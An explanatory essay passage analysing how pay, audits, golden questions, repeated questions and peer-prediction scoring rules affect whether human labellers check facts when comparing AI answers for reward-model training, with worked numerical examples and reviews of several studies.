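The rate Dubois and colleagues paid gives a realistic value for c, at least for crowd work in 2023. They aimed to pay $15 an hour and estimated that comparing a pair would usually take no more than a minute, so they offered $0.25 a pair. If a check takes six minutes, the labeller gives up the pay for six other pairs, so c is $1.50.

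The six minutes and all the remaining numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the company audits 5% of labels, and labellers who check are right 95% of the time. Those who don't check are right on 90% of ordinary pairs but only 20% of conflict pairs. If one pair in ten is a conflict pair, they are right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 83%, of the time. The smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile is then

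B = $1.50/(0.05 × (0.95 - 0.83)) = $250.

This bonus is a thousand times what the labeller earns for the comparison itself. A labeller who checks would win it on 4.75% of pairs, so the company would pay an average of $11.88 per pair in bonuses for $1.50 worth of work. A labeller who never checked would still collect an average of $10.38 per pair.

The bonus has to be so large partly because most checks don't change the label. Checking raises accuracy by 75 percentage points on conflict pairs but only 5 on ordinary ones, and labellers can't tell which kind they have until they check. As models make fewer errors, conflict pairs become rarer and the average gain from checking falls.

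Labellers also have to act on their own estimate of u, which may be wrong. Someone who believes that their unchecked labels are right 93% of the time expects a check to add only 2 percentage points. They would need a bonus of $1,500 to cover the cost of checking. With a $250 bonus, they would expect a check to earn them $0.25 and cost them $1.50, so they would skip it. Conflict pairs may encourage this overconfidence, because the confident tone and citation that mislead the labeller also make a search seem unnecessary.

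The required bonus also depends on the value of the labeller's time. Dubois and colleagues' workers earned a median of $21 an hour, more than the target. At $0.25 a pair, that means a typical worker spent about 43 seconds on each. Advertised pay is now much higher, though the figures include work for experts. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gave a median of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, based on 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms.

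| Change to the example | Cost of a check | Share audited | Expected gain in accuracy | Smallest bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.50 | 5% | 12 points | $250 |
| Labeller believes unchecked labels are right 93% of the time | $1.50 | 5% | 2 points | $1,500 |
| Labeller's time is worth $21 an hour | $2.10 | 5% | 12 points | $350 |
| Labeller's time is worth $50 an hour | $5.00 | 5% | 12 points | $833 |
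| Company audits one label in five | $1.50 | 20% | 12 points | $62.50 |
| A check takes one minute | $0.25 | 5% | 12 points | $42 |

Six minutes is a plausible length for a check, but the published timings don't separate checking from reading. Labellers in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) took 150 seconds per evaluation on average. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), where the questions were deliberately hard and the answers long, just choosing the better of two answers took 419 seconds. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, provides the closest thing to a timing for careful work. Its 29 professional annotators could use any tools to verify facts, and each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes.

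### Labellers who care about the work

So far the labeller has weighed nothing but money. Many people want to do a job properly whether or not anyone looks, and Katya liked her first project, which she said felt like having a real job. Suppose a labeller would give up an amount v to turn a wrong label into a right one. That motive applies to every label, audited or not, so the condition becomes

(rB + v)(a - u) ≥ c.

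Without a bonus, the labeller in the example checks if v is at least $12.50. That is a twentieth of the $250 bonus, but still a lot to care about a comparison that pays $0.25. If the labeller would feel bad about skipping the check whether or not the label was right, that feeling only needs to be as bad as losing $1.50 for them to check.

Caring about the finished model gives a labeller less reason to check than taking pride in their own labels does. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* summarises the economist Bengt Holmström's analysis of teamwork, in which people who share the results of joint work each put in less effort than would be best for the group, because each receives only part of the benefit of their own effort. Dubois and colleagues planned to collect labels on about 20,000 pairs. One more correct label among that many barely changes the model, which the labeller may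 never use.

Time limits can stop even a conscientious labeller from checking. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes taking up AI training work after a government career in which he often told staff to double- and triple-check their work. His new tasks, which included reviewing AI output, had timers. The platform calculated his performance from the time he spent, and if he went over the limit, it gave the task to someone else. He calls this "a crazy reverse incentive" for work that needs accuracy. The timer raises c in the condition, since a six-minute search takes up his time and might also lose him the task and lower his score.

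Salomons saw only a small part of one operation, but even researchers can mistake care for inattention. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* treats very short times combined with identical scores for several answers as a possible sign of negligence, which seems reasonable, but it treats times above 1,000 seconds the same way. Some of those slow labellers may have stopped working, but a labeller who spent 17 minutes tracking down the 2019 trial would also have exceeded 1,000 seconds.

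Hourly pay without a speed target removes most of the financial cost of checking. The *Cheems* annotators worked standard business hours and could take time to verify facts, though they presumably had some idea how many comparisons their managers expected each day. The rest of c is the tedium of searching, which can be considerable after thirty comparisons in a day.

### The threat of losing work

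A labeller with no bonus to gain may still have a job to lose. Let L be the value of keeping it, meaning the amount by which the labeller's future earnings there exceed what they could earn elsewhere, and let d be the chance that an audited mistake leads to dismissal. The threat makes checking worthwhile if

rdL(a - u) ≥ c.

If every audited mistake led to dismissal, L would have to be $250, the same as the bonus. A company that did this would soon run out of labellers, since even careful ones get 5% of cases wrong in this example. If one audited mistake in ten leads to dismissal, L has to be $2,500.

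A job's value depends on how long it is likely to last. A labeller who works 20 hours a week at $15 an hour, and could earn $10 an hour elsewhere, gains $100 a week from the job. If the project has a 95% chance of continuing after each week, the labeller can expect another 19 weeks and has $1,900 to lose. At 50%, this falls to one more week and $100, which isn't enough to justify checking an answer even if a single audited mistake means dismissal.

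Some projects seem closer to the second case. Salomons learned from an automated email in the middle of the night that his project was over. Katya was saving for a deposit on a flat when her first project stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled. Her next offer came on a Sunday. Shaken by the sudden end of the first job, she accepted, had an introductory meeting 45 minutes after signing, and worked until she had to sleep. Insecurity made her work longer hours, but not necessarily check more carefully.

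Dismissal also has to depend on accuracy, and labellers have to believe it does. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre relays accounts from contractors who trained AI for Uber. Uber had told two of them to expect 20 to 40 hours a week. Some contractors got close to full-time work, but others got none and had to ask again the following week. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* relays an allegation that GlobalLogic, which supplied raters to Google, gradually replaced experienced people with cheaper ones after they asked for better pay. Workers who see colleagues lose hours for causes unrelated to their labels have little reason to think checking will protect them.

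When companies remove people for poor work, they may catch only the most obvious cases. Dubois and colleagues compared each worker's choices with those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and dropped one worker who agreed with it only about half the time, the rate expected by chance. This test wouldn't catch someone who chose by appearance if GPT-4 tended to choose the same way. The workers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the study's panel of AI judges, which included versions of GPT-4, did so 64% of the time. For answers with a list, the figures were 69% and 63%.

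The entrance test had a similar weakness. Dubois and colleagues kept 16 of 34 applicants, and all 16 had agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of a set of test comparisons. A labeller who knows they are taking a test can check every answer and stop once hired. The prospect of future work can also encourage dishonesty. Hao and Duan cite evidence that a substantial number of Mechanical Turk workers give false answers to screening questions, such as those about their experience, to get better-paid tasks.

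### Labellers who see nothing to check

Some labellers may never consider checking, let alone decide against it, because they were instructed to do something else. Contractors who rated answers from Google's chatbot Bard had to watch for misleading content, but according to Fortune (2023), they were to judge this "based on your current knowledge or quick web search". The guidelines for rating helpfulness included the sentence "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". A contractor who looked briefly at the false paracetamol answer and rated it highly for helpfulness may have been following Google's instructions.

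Google warned raters about errors in at least one task. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a task in which workers received an answer with sources for some of its sentences. Google cautioned in its document that such answers often misrepresented the evidence or went beyond it. Workers sometimes had as little as three minutes to respond.

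Dubois and colleagues also warned their workers that AI responses often make things up. But accuracy was only one of several things to consider, along with whether the answer was helpful, whether the language was natural and which answer the worker found more pleasing. The guidelines ended by telling workers to use their own judgement and preference. Someone who followed them could reasonably choose the better-written answer without looking anything up, especially as the whole comparison was expected to take no more than a minute.

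A labeller may also decide not to check because the question doesn't ask them to. Coyne suggests that a company seeking evidence about a fact might ask, "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" That directs attention to truth, but a labeller can answer it honestly from memory. If the company wants the labeller to look up the dose, it would have to ask for that, for example by requiring a link to the source.

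A labeller who assumes that both answers are factually correct expects to be just as accurate without checking. For them a - u is zero, so no bonus is large enough to satisfy the condition. A company could change that assumption by telling labellers how often polished answers are false, or by showing them the comparisons they got wrong.

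## Bonuses tied to questions with known answers

A company can pay a bonus for correct labels only on pairs where it already knows which answer is better. Companies mix these pairs into the ordinary work to test labellers, and call them known-answer items, gold questions or golden questions. Someone has to establish the right answer to each one, so a company usually has few of them compared with the labels it buys. It also has to decide how test results should affect pay.

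### If the company could see the effort

Liu and colleagues assume, as before, that a labeller judges some comparisons carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. In their model of the contract, the labeller chooses the share to judge carefully, η. Each further increase in η takes at least as much effort as the last. The company gains from more care, but each further increase is worth no more to it than the last.

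If the company could see η, it would offer a fixed wage for a stated amount of care, just high enough for the labeller to prefer this job to their next best option. It would choose the level of care that maximises the value of the labels minus the wage. Economists call this the first-best outcome. With the functions in Liu and colleagues' main numerical example, it is about 94% care, because the last few per cent would cost more in wages than they are worth.

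In practice, pay can depend only on test results. The labeller must still prefer the job to the alternatives, but the contract must now also be incentive-compatible, meaning that, under the model's assumptions, the labeller earns the most by doing what the company wants. The best contract that meets both conditions gives the second-best outcome. Liu and colleagues study how far this outcome falls short of the first-best.

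The shortfall arises because tests involve luck and most people dislike risking their pay. Suppose a labeller values money by its square root, so that $400 is worth only twice as much to them as $100, and would do a careful job for a guaranteed $100. If they are paid only when they pass a test, and careful labellers pass it 80% of the time, the company must offer $156.25 for a pass to make the deal equally attractive. The company then pays $125 on average, and the extra $25 only compensates the labeller for the risk. With a more reliable test that careful labellers pass 95% of the time, the average payment falls to about $105.

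A labeller who cares only about average pay needs no such compensation. The company could reach the first-best with a single test question by making pay depend steeply on the result and cutting the base wage to match. But the base wage might have to be negative. Suppose a care level of η costs the labeller $100 × η² for a batch of work, the company wants 90% care, and the labeller could earn $100 elsewhere. If careful labels always pass the test and labels chosen by coin toss pass half the time, the company has to pay $360 for a pass and charge the labeller $161 at the start.

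Few labellers would accept that, or could afford it. Economists call it limited liability when a worker can be paid nothing but cannot be fined. Under this condition, the company in this example could still offer the $360 reward but drop the charge. It would then pay $342 on average for work that the labeller would have done for $181.

### Expert audits and repeated questions

An obvious way to test labellers is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often they agree. Suppose a share p of careful labellers would choose answer A, and the expert chooses A with probability p_e. The labeller and the expert then agree with probability

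1/2 + 2η(p - 1/2)(p_e - 1/2).

If people are almost evenly divided over a pair, agreement with the expert reveals very little, because even a careful labeller will often disagree.

Liu and colleagues therefore propose asking the same labeller some questions twice. A coin-tosser gives the same label both times half the time. A careful labeller does so with probability 1 - δ/2, where δ is small if their opinions are stable. Overall, the two labels match with probability

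1/2 + η(1 - δ)/2.

This doesn't depend on what anyone else prefers, and the company doesn't need an expert. The table compares the two tests, using δ = 0.02 from the paper's numerical example.

| Test | Never careful | Careful on 80% of pairs | Always careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert audit, opinion divided 60 to 40 | 50% | 51.6% | 52% |
| Expert audit, opinion divided 90 to 10 | 50% | 75.6% | 82% |
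| Repeated question | 50% | 89.2% | 99% |

With 40 repeated questions and a pass mark of 39 matches, a labeller who is always careful fails about 6% of the time. One who is careful on only 80% of pairs passes about 6% of the time. Expert audits would need about 390 pairs to distinguish the two labellers equally well when opinion is divided 90 to 10.

Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from real data. They calculated the lowest error rate any audit could achieve, even if the expert knew exactly how opinion was divided on every pair. On three preference datasets, PKU, Helpsteer and Ultra, an audit needed 100 to 500 labels to reduce the combined risk of passing careless labellers and failing careful ones to a reasonable level. A fourth dataset, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If a labeller produces 1,000 labels a week, a company might have to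 inspect several hundred of them for a weekly assessment. Liu and colleagues point out that the company could then hire the experts to do the labelling instead, although it would still need a way to assess them.

Questions of fact suit audits better, because an expert can look up the paracetamol dose instead of guessing at public opinion. If the expert is always right and careful labellers are right 95% of the time, about 95 audits are enough to tell the same two labellers apart. But at six minutes a check, that takes the expert nine and a half hours for each labeller. Known-answer items take less of the expert's time per labeller, because the expert checks each pair once and the company can then test many people with it.

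Repeated questions cost even less, but the formula holds only if someone who judged a pair carefully the first time does so again. If a labeller is careful 80% of the time, independently on each showing, their two labels match in 81% of cases instead of 89%. A labeller who recognises a repeated question can also copy their earlier choice.

### Why labellers stop just above the pass mark

The simplest contract pays a base wage plus a bonus if the labeller passes the test. Suppose the company repeats 100 questions and pays the bonus for at least 90 matching labels. A labeller with 82% care averages 90 matching labels. Someone who is always careful is almost certain to get the bonus, someone with 90% care gets it 97% of the time, and someone with 80% care gets it 48% of the time. The bonus therefore gives labellers a strong reason not to fall to 80% care, but only a weak reason to go from 90%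 to 100%.

More test questions help the labeller judge how much care is enough. With 1,000 repeated questions and the same 90% pass mark, they can cut their care to 85% and still get the bonus 97% of the time. As the number of test questions, n, grows, the labeller's best choice moves towards the pass mark but stays above it by a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of (log n)/n.

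The company can raise the pass mark to get the care it wants, but labellers will again work close enough to the mark to fail sometimes, and the company has to compensate them for that risk. Labellers are harder to control when they can always check slightly fewer pairs, and Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the first-best then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Earlier work by the economists Frick, Iijima and Ishii showed that it would shrink exponentially if labellers could choose only from a fixed list of effort levels.

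Linear pay avoids the sharp cut-off by paying the same amount for each test question passed. A little extra care then raises expected pay equally at every level of care, and luck averages out over many questions. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of test questions, and no other contract can improve on that rate. Going from 100 to 400 test questions cuts the shortfall to a quarter with linear pay, but only to about 44% with a pass-or-fail bonus, which would need about 1,060 questions to reach a quarter. These rates apply when there are many questions, so they don't show which contract is better for a labeller who sees only ten.

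Linear pay has a practical drawback, according to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, a later paper by much the same team. With a pass mark, the company can roughly predict how much care labellers will take, because they settle near the mark. With linear pay, their care depends on how burdensome each of them finds the work, which the company may not know.

A better test helps under either contract. In the model, the usefulness of one test question is

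c²/(1 - c²η²),

where c measures how strongly the result depends on care. This quantity is called the Fisher information, and the shortfall under linear pay is inversely proportional to it. For a repeated question with δ = 0.02, c is 0.98, while for an expert audit with opinion divided 90 to 10 it is 0.64. At 90% care, one repeated question is therefore worth about seven audits. That advantage depends on the assumption that careless labellers toss coins.

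### Do the bonuses make people more careful?

The golden-questions paper also describes an experiment with real workers. The researchers wanted test questions that had clear answers and looked like the rest of the work. To find them, they used a reward model to predict how likely people were to prefer each answer in a pair, and chose the pairs where this probability was furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time among the tenth of pairs it was most certain about.

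They then recruited 90 people through Prolific to compare nine pairs of answers each, two of which were golden questions. Half the workers saw the two golden questions as the reward model had selected them. The others saw the same questions with an added instruction to select a particular answer, a common type of attention check in surveys. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half their base pay by getting both golden questions right.

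| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven, workers who got both right | Accuracy on the other seven, workers who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that ordinary-looking questions are better at identifying good workers, but the evidence is thin. Each worker answered only seven other questions, so chance could easily move the difference between the two gaps by 5 points, more than the 4.1 points observed. One of the added instructions also contradicted the rest of the task. Workers were supposed to choose the safer answer, but on a question about using social media to hurt an ex-partner, the added instruction was to select the answer that explained how. A worker who conscientiously chose the safer answer failed the check.

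The experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because every worker was offered it. People who would have worked carefully for the base pay alone were probably more likely to get the golden questions right, which would produce the same gaps. To measure the effect of the bonus, the researchers would have had to withhold it from a random group and compare the two groups' accuracy on the other questions. Identifying careless workers is still useful to a company that can drop them or discard their labels, but then the gain comes from changing who does the work.

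It is also unclear how far the results apply to checking facts. The seven other questions had fairly obvious answers, because the researchers had chosen pairs for which another reward model's scores strongly supported the recorded preference. Workers could judge safety just by reading the answers. For example, one question asked for a businessman's home address, and a worker could choose the safer answer without checking whether the address was right.

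An experiment at Amazon comes closer to isolating the effect of the bonus. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to draw boxes around faces in photographs, and scored the boxes from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched the correct ones. The average score was 73.7 without test questions. In other versions, one task in five was a test, and workers saw their mistakes immediately after submitting it. They scored 75.5 when warned that poor results could exclude them from future tasks, and 74.7 when instead offered a bonus worth half the normal pay for good results. The difference between these two scores was not statistically significant.

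The feedback may have improved workers' ability more than their effort by showing them how to draw better boxes. Some of the improvement may also have come from a change in who did the work, since many workers left after a few tasks when they encountered tests. A later version raised the score to 79.3, but it combined bonuses with a running display of each worker's accuracy and a rule that blocked workers who kept failing, so how much the bonuses contributed is unknown.

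Other studies have found that bonuses work. The golden-questions paper cites a 2011 study by Christopher Harris in which rewards based on questions with known answers improved workers' accuracy. Hettiachchi and colleagues' review of earlier research suggests one reason for the mixed results. Early studies mostly used easy tasks and tended to find that higher pay did not improve quality. Later studies found that it did on tasks where extra time or effort could improve the result. Looking up a drug dose is that kind of task, but none of these experiments tested drug-dose lookups.

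### Labellers who follow surface cues

Both the repeated questions and the contracts are based on the assumption that careless labellers answer at random. Neither paper calculates what happens if they follow surface cues instead, though the calculation is simple.

A labeller who never checks and always picks the more polished answer will give the same label every time they see a pair, so they pass any test of self-consistency. They do slightly better than a careful labeller, whose labels match 99% of the time when δ is 0.02. A bonus for consistency could therefore make matters worse, because the easiest way to earn it is to follow a simple rule, such as choosing the longer answer.

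An expert audit would catch some of this labeller's mistakes, but the company might misinterpret them. In the earlier bonus example, a labeller who never checked was right on 90% of ordinary pairs, 20% of conflict pairs and 83% of pairs overall. Suppose the expert is always right and careful labellers are right 95% of the time. If the company assumes that all other labels are random guesses, right half the time, it will conclude that this labeller was careful on 73% of pairs when they checked none.

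A labeller's result on known-answer items depends on how many of them are conflict pairs. The table shows how often the same labeller would pass a 30-item test with a pass mark of 24.

| Items in the test | Chance of passing without checking |
|---|---|
| 30 ordinary pairs | 97% |
| 27 ordinary pairs, 3 conflict pairs | 80% |
| 20 ordinary pairs, 10 conflict pairs | 2.5% |

A labeller who checks and is right 95% of the time on both kinds of pair would pass more than 99.9% of the time in every row. Checking therefore raises the chance of getting the bonus by less than 3 percentage points with only ordinary pairs, but by more than 97 points with ten conflict pairs. The same bonus thus gives labellers over thirty times as much incentive to check when the ten conflict pairs are included.

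The middle row has the same proportion of conflict pairs as the work itself, one in ten. If a company built its test by drawing pairs at random and having an expert find the right answers, this labeller would still pass four times out of five. The company has to include conflict pairs deliberately, for instance by writing sentinel items, in which the effortless choice is wrong.

Choosing items by a reward model's certainty could remove the pairs that reveal whether a labeller checks the answers. The reward model in the earlier example, trained on labels that favour polish, predicts that 84% of labellers will choose the accurate answer in an ordinary pair, but only 48% in a conflict pair. Certainty, measured as in the golden-questions paper by twice the distance from 50%, is 0.68 for ordinary pairs and 0.04 for conflict pairs. A company that kept only the most certain pairs would therefore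 discard the conflict pairs.

Real reward models are more complicated, and may pick the true answer in some conflict pairs with high confidence. But most labellers probably noticed the error in those pairs, so they may not catch many people. A reward model that gave more weight to polish could also pick the wrong answer with high confidence. If accuracy were worth 0.5 points and polish 3, instead of 0.79 and 0.87, the model would predict that 92% of labellers prefer the false answer in a conflict pair. The company might then use that pair as a golden question with the wrong label, and withhold the bonus from labellers who had checked.

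The researchers' accuracy test wouldn't reveal this problem, because it mostly compares the reward model with existing preferences. If the people who supplied those preferences also favoured polished answers, agreement would still be high. The paper suggests having human experts review the reward model's selection. By checking the facts, they could remove mislabelled items, but they couldn't restore conflict pairs that the reward model had already left out.

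### Labellers who recognise the test

Known-answer items lose much of their value if labellers can tell which they are, because people can then be careful only on the tests. A company usually shows each test question to many more workers than an ordinary question, so workers who compare the questions they were shown can work out which are probably tests. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, simulated the effect using records of two real jobs in which crowd workers classified sentences from political texts.

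In the first job, 336 workers had made 29,594 judgements. When about 4% of the questions were tests, the simulated workers needed to answer only two questions in ten once they had shared enough information, and could finish in a fifth of the time. In the second job, with 76,183 judgements by 230 workers, they could skip about half of the questions. Their measured accuracy fell by 4% but stayed above the 70% they needed to keep working. The company would have seen acceptable test results even though many of the other answers were worthless.

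These figures assume that every worker shares information. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, a longer version of the study by Checco, Bates and Demartini, also considers smaller groups. They estimate that if only 10% of workers took part, those workers would save negligible time.

The longer version also tested how real workers behave when they know which questions are probably tests. They spent more time on those questions but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work improved. This contradicts the simulation's assumption that workers would skip the other questions. However, people who know they are in an experiment may behave better than people doing a long day of paid work.

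Companies can make tests harder to recognise by using more of them, but this is expensive. In the first job, Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of test questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would have added 54% to the cost of the crowd work. Workers in that job judged how relevant documents were to a search. Medical test questions might cost more, because someone has to write a convincing false answer and check the true one. Checco and colleagues see more promise in keeping workers for longer. If fewer people do the same amount of work and nobody sees the same test twice, each test question appears less often and is harder to pick out. Keeping workers for longer is difficult when projects end after two days, as Katya's did.

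### Using two models as a test

When users compare answers in a chatbot, they choose the questions, so the company can't easily mix in questions with known answers. It also can't ask users to judge the same pair again. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two answers with different models, one known to be better. Attentive users should then choose the better model's answers more often than careless users do.

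Let μ (mu) be the share of comparisons in which attentive users prefer the stronger model. A user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

1/2 + η(μ - 1/2).

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model about 37 times in 50 comparisons, and a user choosing at random would do so about 25 times. The company needs a separate estimate of μ, because a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 chooses the stronger model as often, on average, as a user with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest asking engineers or language experts to label a few dozen pairs. An algorithm then estimates how attentiveness varies among users, and the company trains only on labels from those who seem attentive.

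The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. When users paid attention, they chose whichever answer a reward model scored higher, and otherwise they chose at random. The researchers trained a language model on the choices, both with all users included and with the fifth who seemed least attentive removed, and measured how often its answers beat those of the original model.

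| Share of comparisons won by the stronger model | Trained on all users | Trained on users who seemed attentive | Trained on users who really were attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The method only works if the two answers differ in quality. In the last row, the same model wrote both answers, so attentive and careless users were indistinguishable and filtering didn't help. A large difference makes users easier to assess, but they then see a poor answer in many comparisons, and those pairs may be less useful for training.

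A user who follows surface cues would also pass this test if the stronger model writes more polished answers. In the example with μ = 0.74, someone who chose by polish and picked the stronger model 37 times in 50 would look fully attentive. The company could instead pair an accurate model that writes plainly with a less accurate one told to sound authoritative. Users who chose by polish would then favour the less accurate model, while users who chose at random would favour neither. But the company would have to give answers designed to mislead to people with real questions, including some about drug doses.

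## Paying labellers for agreeing with one another

A test with known answers covers only the few pairs that an expert has already checked. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, call such tests "very wasteful of effort" at the scale a company would need. They propose paying people according to how well their answers match other people's answers to the same questions, an approach called peer prediction. Two labellers who separately look up the maximum dose of paracetamol will usually mark the same answer, so a match is some evidence that both of them looked. The evidence is weaker if they could have matched without looking, and much of the research on peer prediction deals with that possibility.

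Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the idea in 2005. Early rules mostly concerned opinions people already held, such as a view of a product they had bought. Dasgupta and Ghosh were among the first to let workers decide how much effort to put into forming a view. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) states a further assumption, that people care about their reports only because of the pay. The theory therefore does not cover a labeller who marks the false answer in the hope of getting a blunter model. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models instead of people, scoring each model's answer by how much it helps another model predict the rest.

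### Matching on a single pair

The simplest rule, called output agreement, pays a bonus whenever two labellers mark the same answer. Suppose everyone checks, is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently. Two labellers then match in 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of comparisons. Someone who tosses a coin instead matches 50% of the time. If a check costs the labeller $1.50, as before, a bonus of $1.50/(0.82 − 0.50), or about $4.69, is enough to make checking worthwhile. The bonus can be this small because every comparison counts, not just the 5% that an expert audits. But the company has to buy at least two labels for every comparison and pay an average of $3.84 in bonuses for each label.

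But labellers can earn more by all marking whichever answer appears first than by checking carefully, because they then match every time without doing any work. In game theory, a situation is an equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Both strategies are equilibria here when everyone follows them, but careful checking leaves each labeller $2.34 a pair after the cost of checking, while always marking the first answer leaves them $4.69.

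Output agreement can distort reports even if nobody tries to coordinate. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) explains that it encourages people to over-report the most common answer. Suppose labellers must say whether an answer contains an error, 5% of answers do, and labellers judge correctly 80% of the time. A labeller who thinks they have found an error should expect a colleague to report one only about 30% of the time, so they can expect to earn more by reporting no error. Honesty earns the most only if each labeller believes, whatever they have seen, that a colleague is more likely to have seen the same thing than anything else.

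### Subtracting agreement that takes no work

Dasgupta and Ghosh's solution is to compare how often two labellers agree on the same pair with how often they would agree anyway. Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, write the score for one shared pair as

1 if the labels match, or 0 if they don't, minus [f₁f₂ + (1 - f₁)(1 - f₂)].

Here f₁ and f₂ are the fractions of other pairs on which each person marked the first answer, counting only pairs the other person didn't label. The part in square brackets is how often their labels would match if they were unrelated. Labellers who always mark the first answer score 1 - 1, or zero. Labellers who toss a coin average 0.5 - 0.5, also zero. If the company shuffles the order of the answers, careful labellers average 0.82 - 0.5, or 0.32.

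Under this rule, full effort followed by an honest report is an equilibrium, and Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. This holds even if labellers differ in ability, act partly at random or treat some pairs differently from others. The model simplifies effort: a labeller either makes full effort at a cost, or makes none and is right exactly half the time.

They also show that if there is any chance, however small, that a pair's labellers include someone who reports truthfully and is right more than half the time, careful work becomes essentially the only equilibrium. The company doesn't have to know who the reliable labellers are.

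Shnayder and colleagues extended the approach to questions with more than two possible responses, such as a five-point scale. They call their rule correlated agreement. On a scale, nearby responses often go together, so one labeller's "A slightly better" may make another's "A clearly better" more likely. The company first finds out which combinations of responses occur on the same item more often than they would by chance. For responses i and j, the excess is

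Δᵢⱼ = P(first labeller gives i, second gives j) - P(first gives i) × P(second gives j).

In Shnayder and colleagues' example, two labellers both give response 1 on 40% of items, both give response 2 on 30%, and differ on the rest. Each gives response 1 on 55% of items, so by chance they would both give it on about 30%. The actual 40% exceeds this by about 10 percentage points. A labeller earns a point if the pair's responses to the same item form a combination that occurs more often than chance predicts, and loses a point if their responses to two different items form such a combination.

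Shnayder and colleagues prove that no behaviour pays more than honest reporting, and that reporting without looking pays strictly less. They again assume that a labeller either makes full effort or makes none and learns nothing about the item. The company needs to know only which excesses are positive, and it can estimate this from the labels if it has enough of them. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that any misreport costs the labeller money if no two responses have the same pattern of positive and negative excesses. If "slightly better" and "clearly better" go together with the same responses from colleagues, for example, a labeller can swap them without losing money.

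One equilibrium remains after this subtraction, in which every labeller checks carefully and then marks the worse answer. They agree as often as honest labellers and earn the same. That would be odd behaviour, though, and a few questions with known answers would expose it.

Liu and Chen also show how a company could choose the size of the bonus without knowing any answers. If labellers are each right with probability p, and make mistakes independently, they match with probability m = p² + (1 - p)². As long as p is at least one half, the company can work backwards:

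p = 1/2 + √(2m - 1)/2.

A match rate of 82% implies that labellers are right 90% of the time. The company can try different bonuses, watch how the match rate changes and stop when more accuracy is no longer worth the price.

### Rules made for comparisons

The rules above treat all items as statistically alike, but comparisons of answers to the same prompt are connected. Someone who learns that A beats B and B beats C can guess that A beats C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment rule on this connection.

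Suppose the company has three answers to the paracetamol question. Ida compares A with B, Jon compares C with B, and Kim compares C with A. Each reports +1 for preferring the first answer named, and -1 for preferring the other. Ida's payment is

Ida's report × Jon's report - Ida's report × Kim's report,

which comes to 2, 0 or -2. She gains by matching Jon and loses by matching Kim. If she thinks A is better than B, she has reason to think that A is good and B is bad, so she should expect C to do better against B than against A. If the Bradley-Terry scores of A, C and B are 1, 0 and -1, for example, C beats B in 73% of comparisons and A in 27%. Ida then earns an average of 0.92 by marking A, and loses 0.92 by marking B.

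The proof assumes that preferences are strongly transitive. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A must beat C more often than A beats B, and more often than B beats C. The Bradley-Terry model has this property. Under that assumption, Ida does best to be honest if the others are. Among equilibria where everyone follows the same strategy, none pays more than honesty, and only the one where everyone reverses their reports pays as much. Chen, Feng and Yu also tested the rule on records of people's sushi preferences. The records didn't fit the assumption perfectly, but honesty still paid better than misreporting.

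The company needs at least three answers to each prompt, and may have to collect up to six times as many comparisons as it planned. A more serious limitation is that the model leaves out effort. It assumes that Ida forms her impression of A and B without any work and only has to decide whether to report it. The theorem therefore shows that she has a reason to say what she thinks, but not that she has a reason to look up the dose first.

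A rule from November 2026 goes back to plain agreement. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) have each labeller rank several answers and compare the ranking with one randomly chosen colleague's. The score depends on how many pairs of answers the two labellers put in the same order. If one ranks four answers A, C, B, D and the other ranks them A, B, D, C, they agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on B against C and on C against D. The number of disagreements, two here, is called the Kendall tau distance.

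Plain agreement works better here than on the question about errors, because a labeller who hasn't yet read the answers has no reason to expect colleagues to prefer any particular one. The proof requires this symmetry. It also requires each labeller to be more likely to perceive any two answers in their true order than in reverse, though some labellers may be much more reliable than others.

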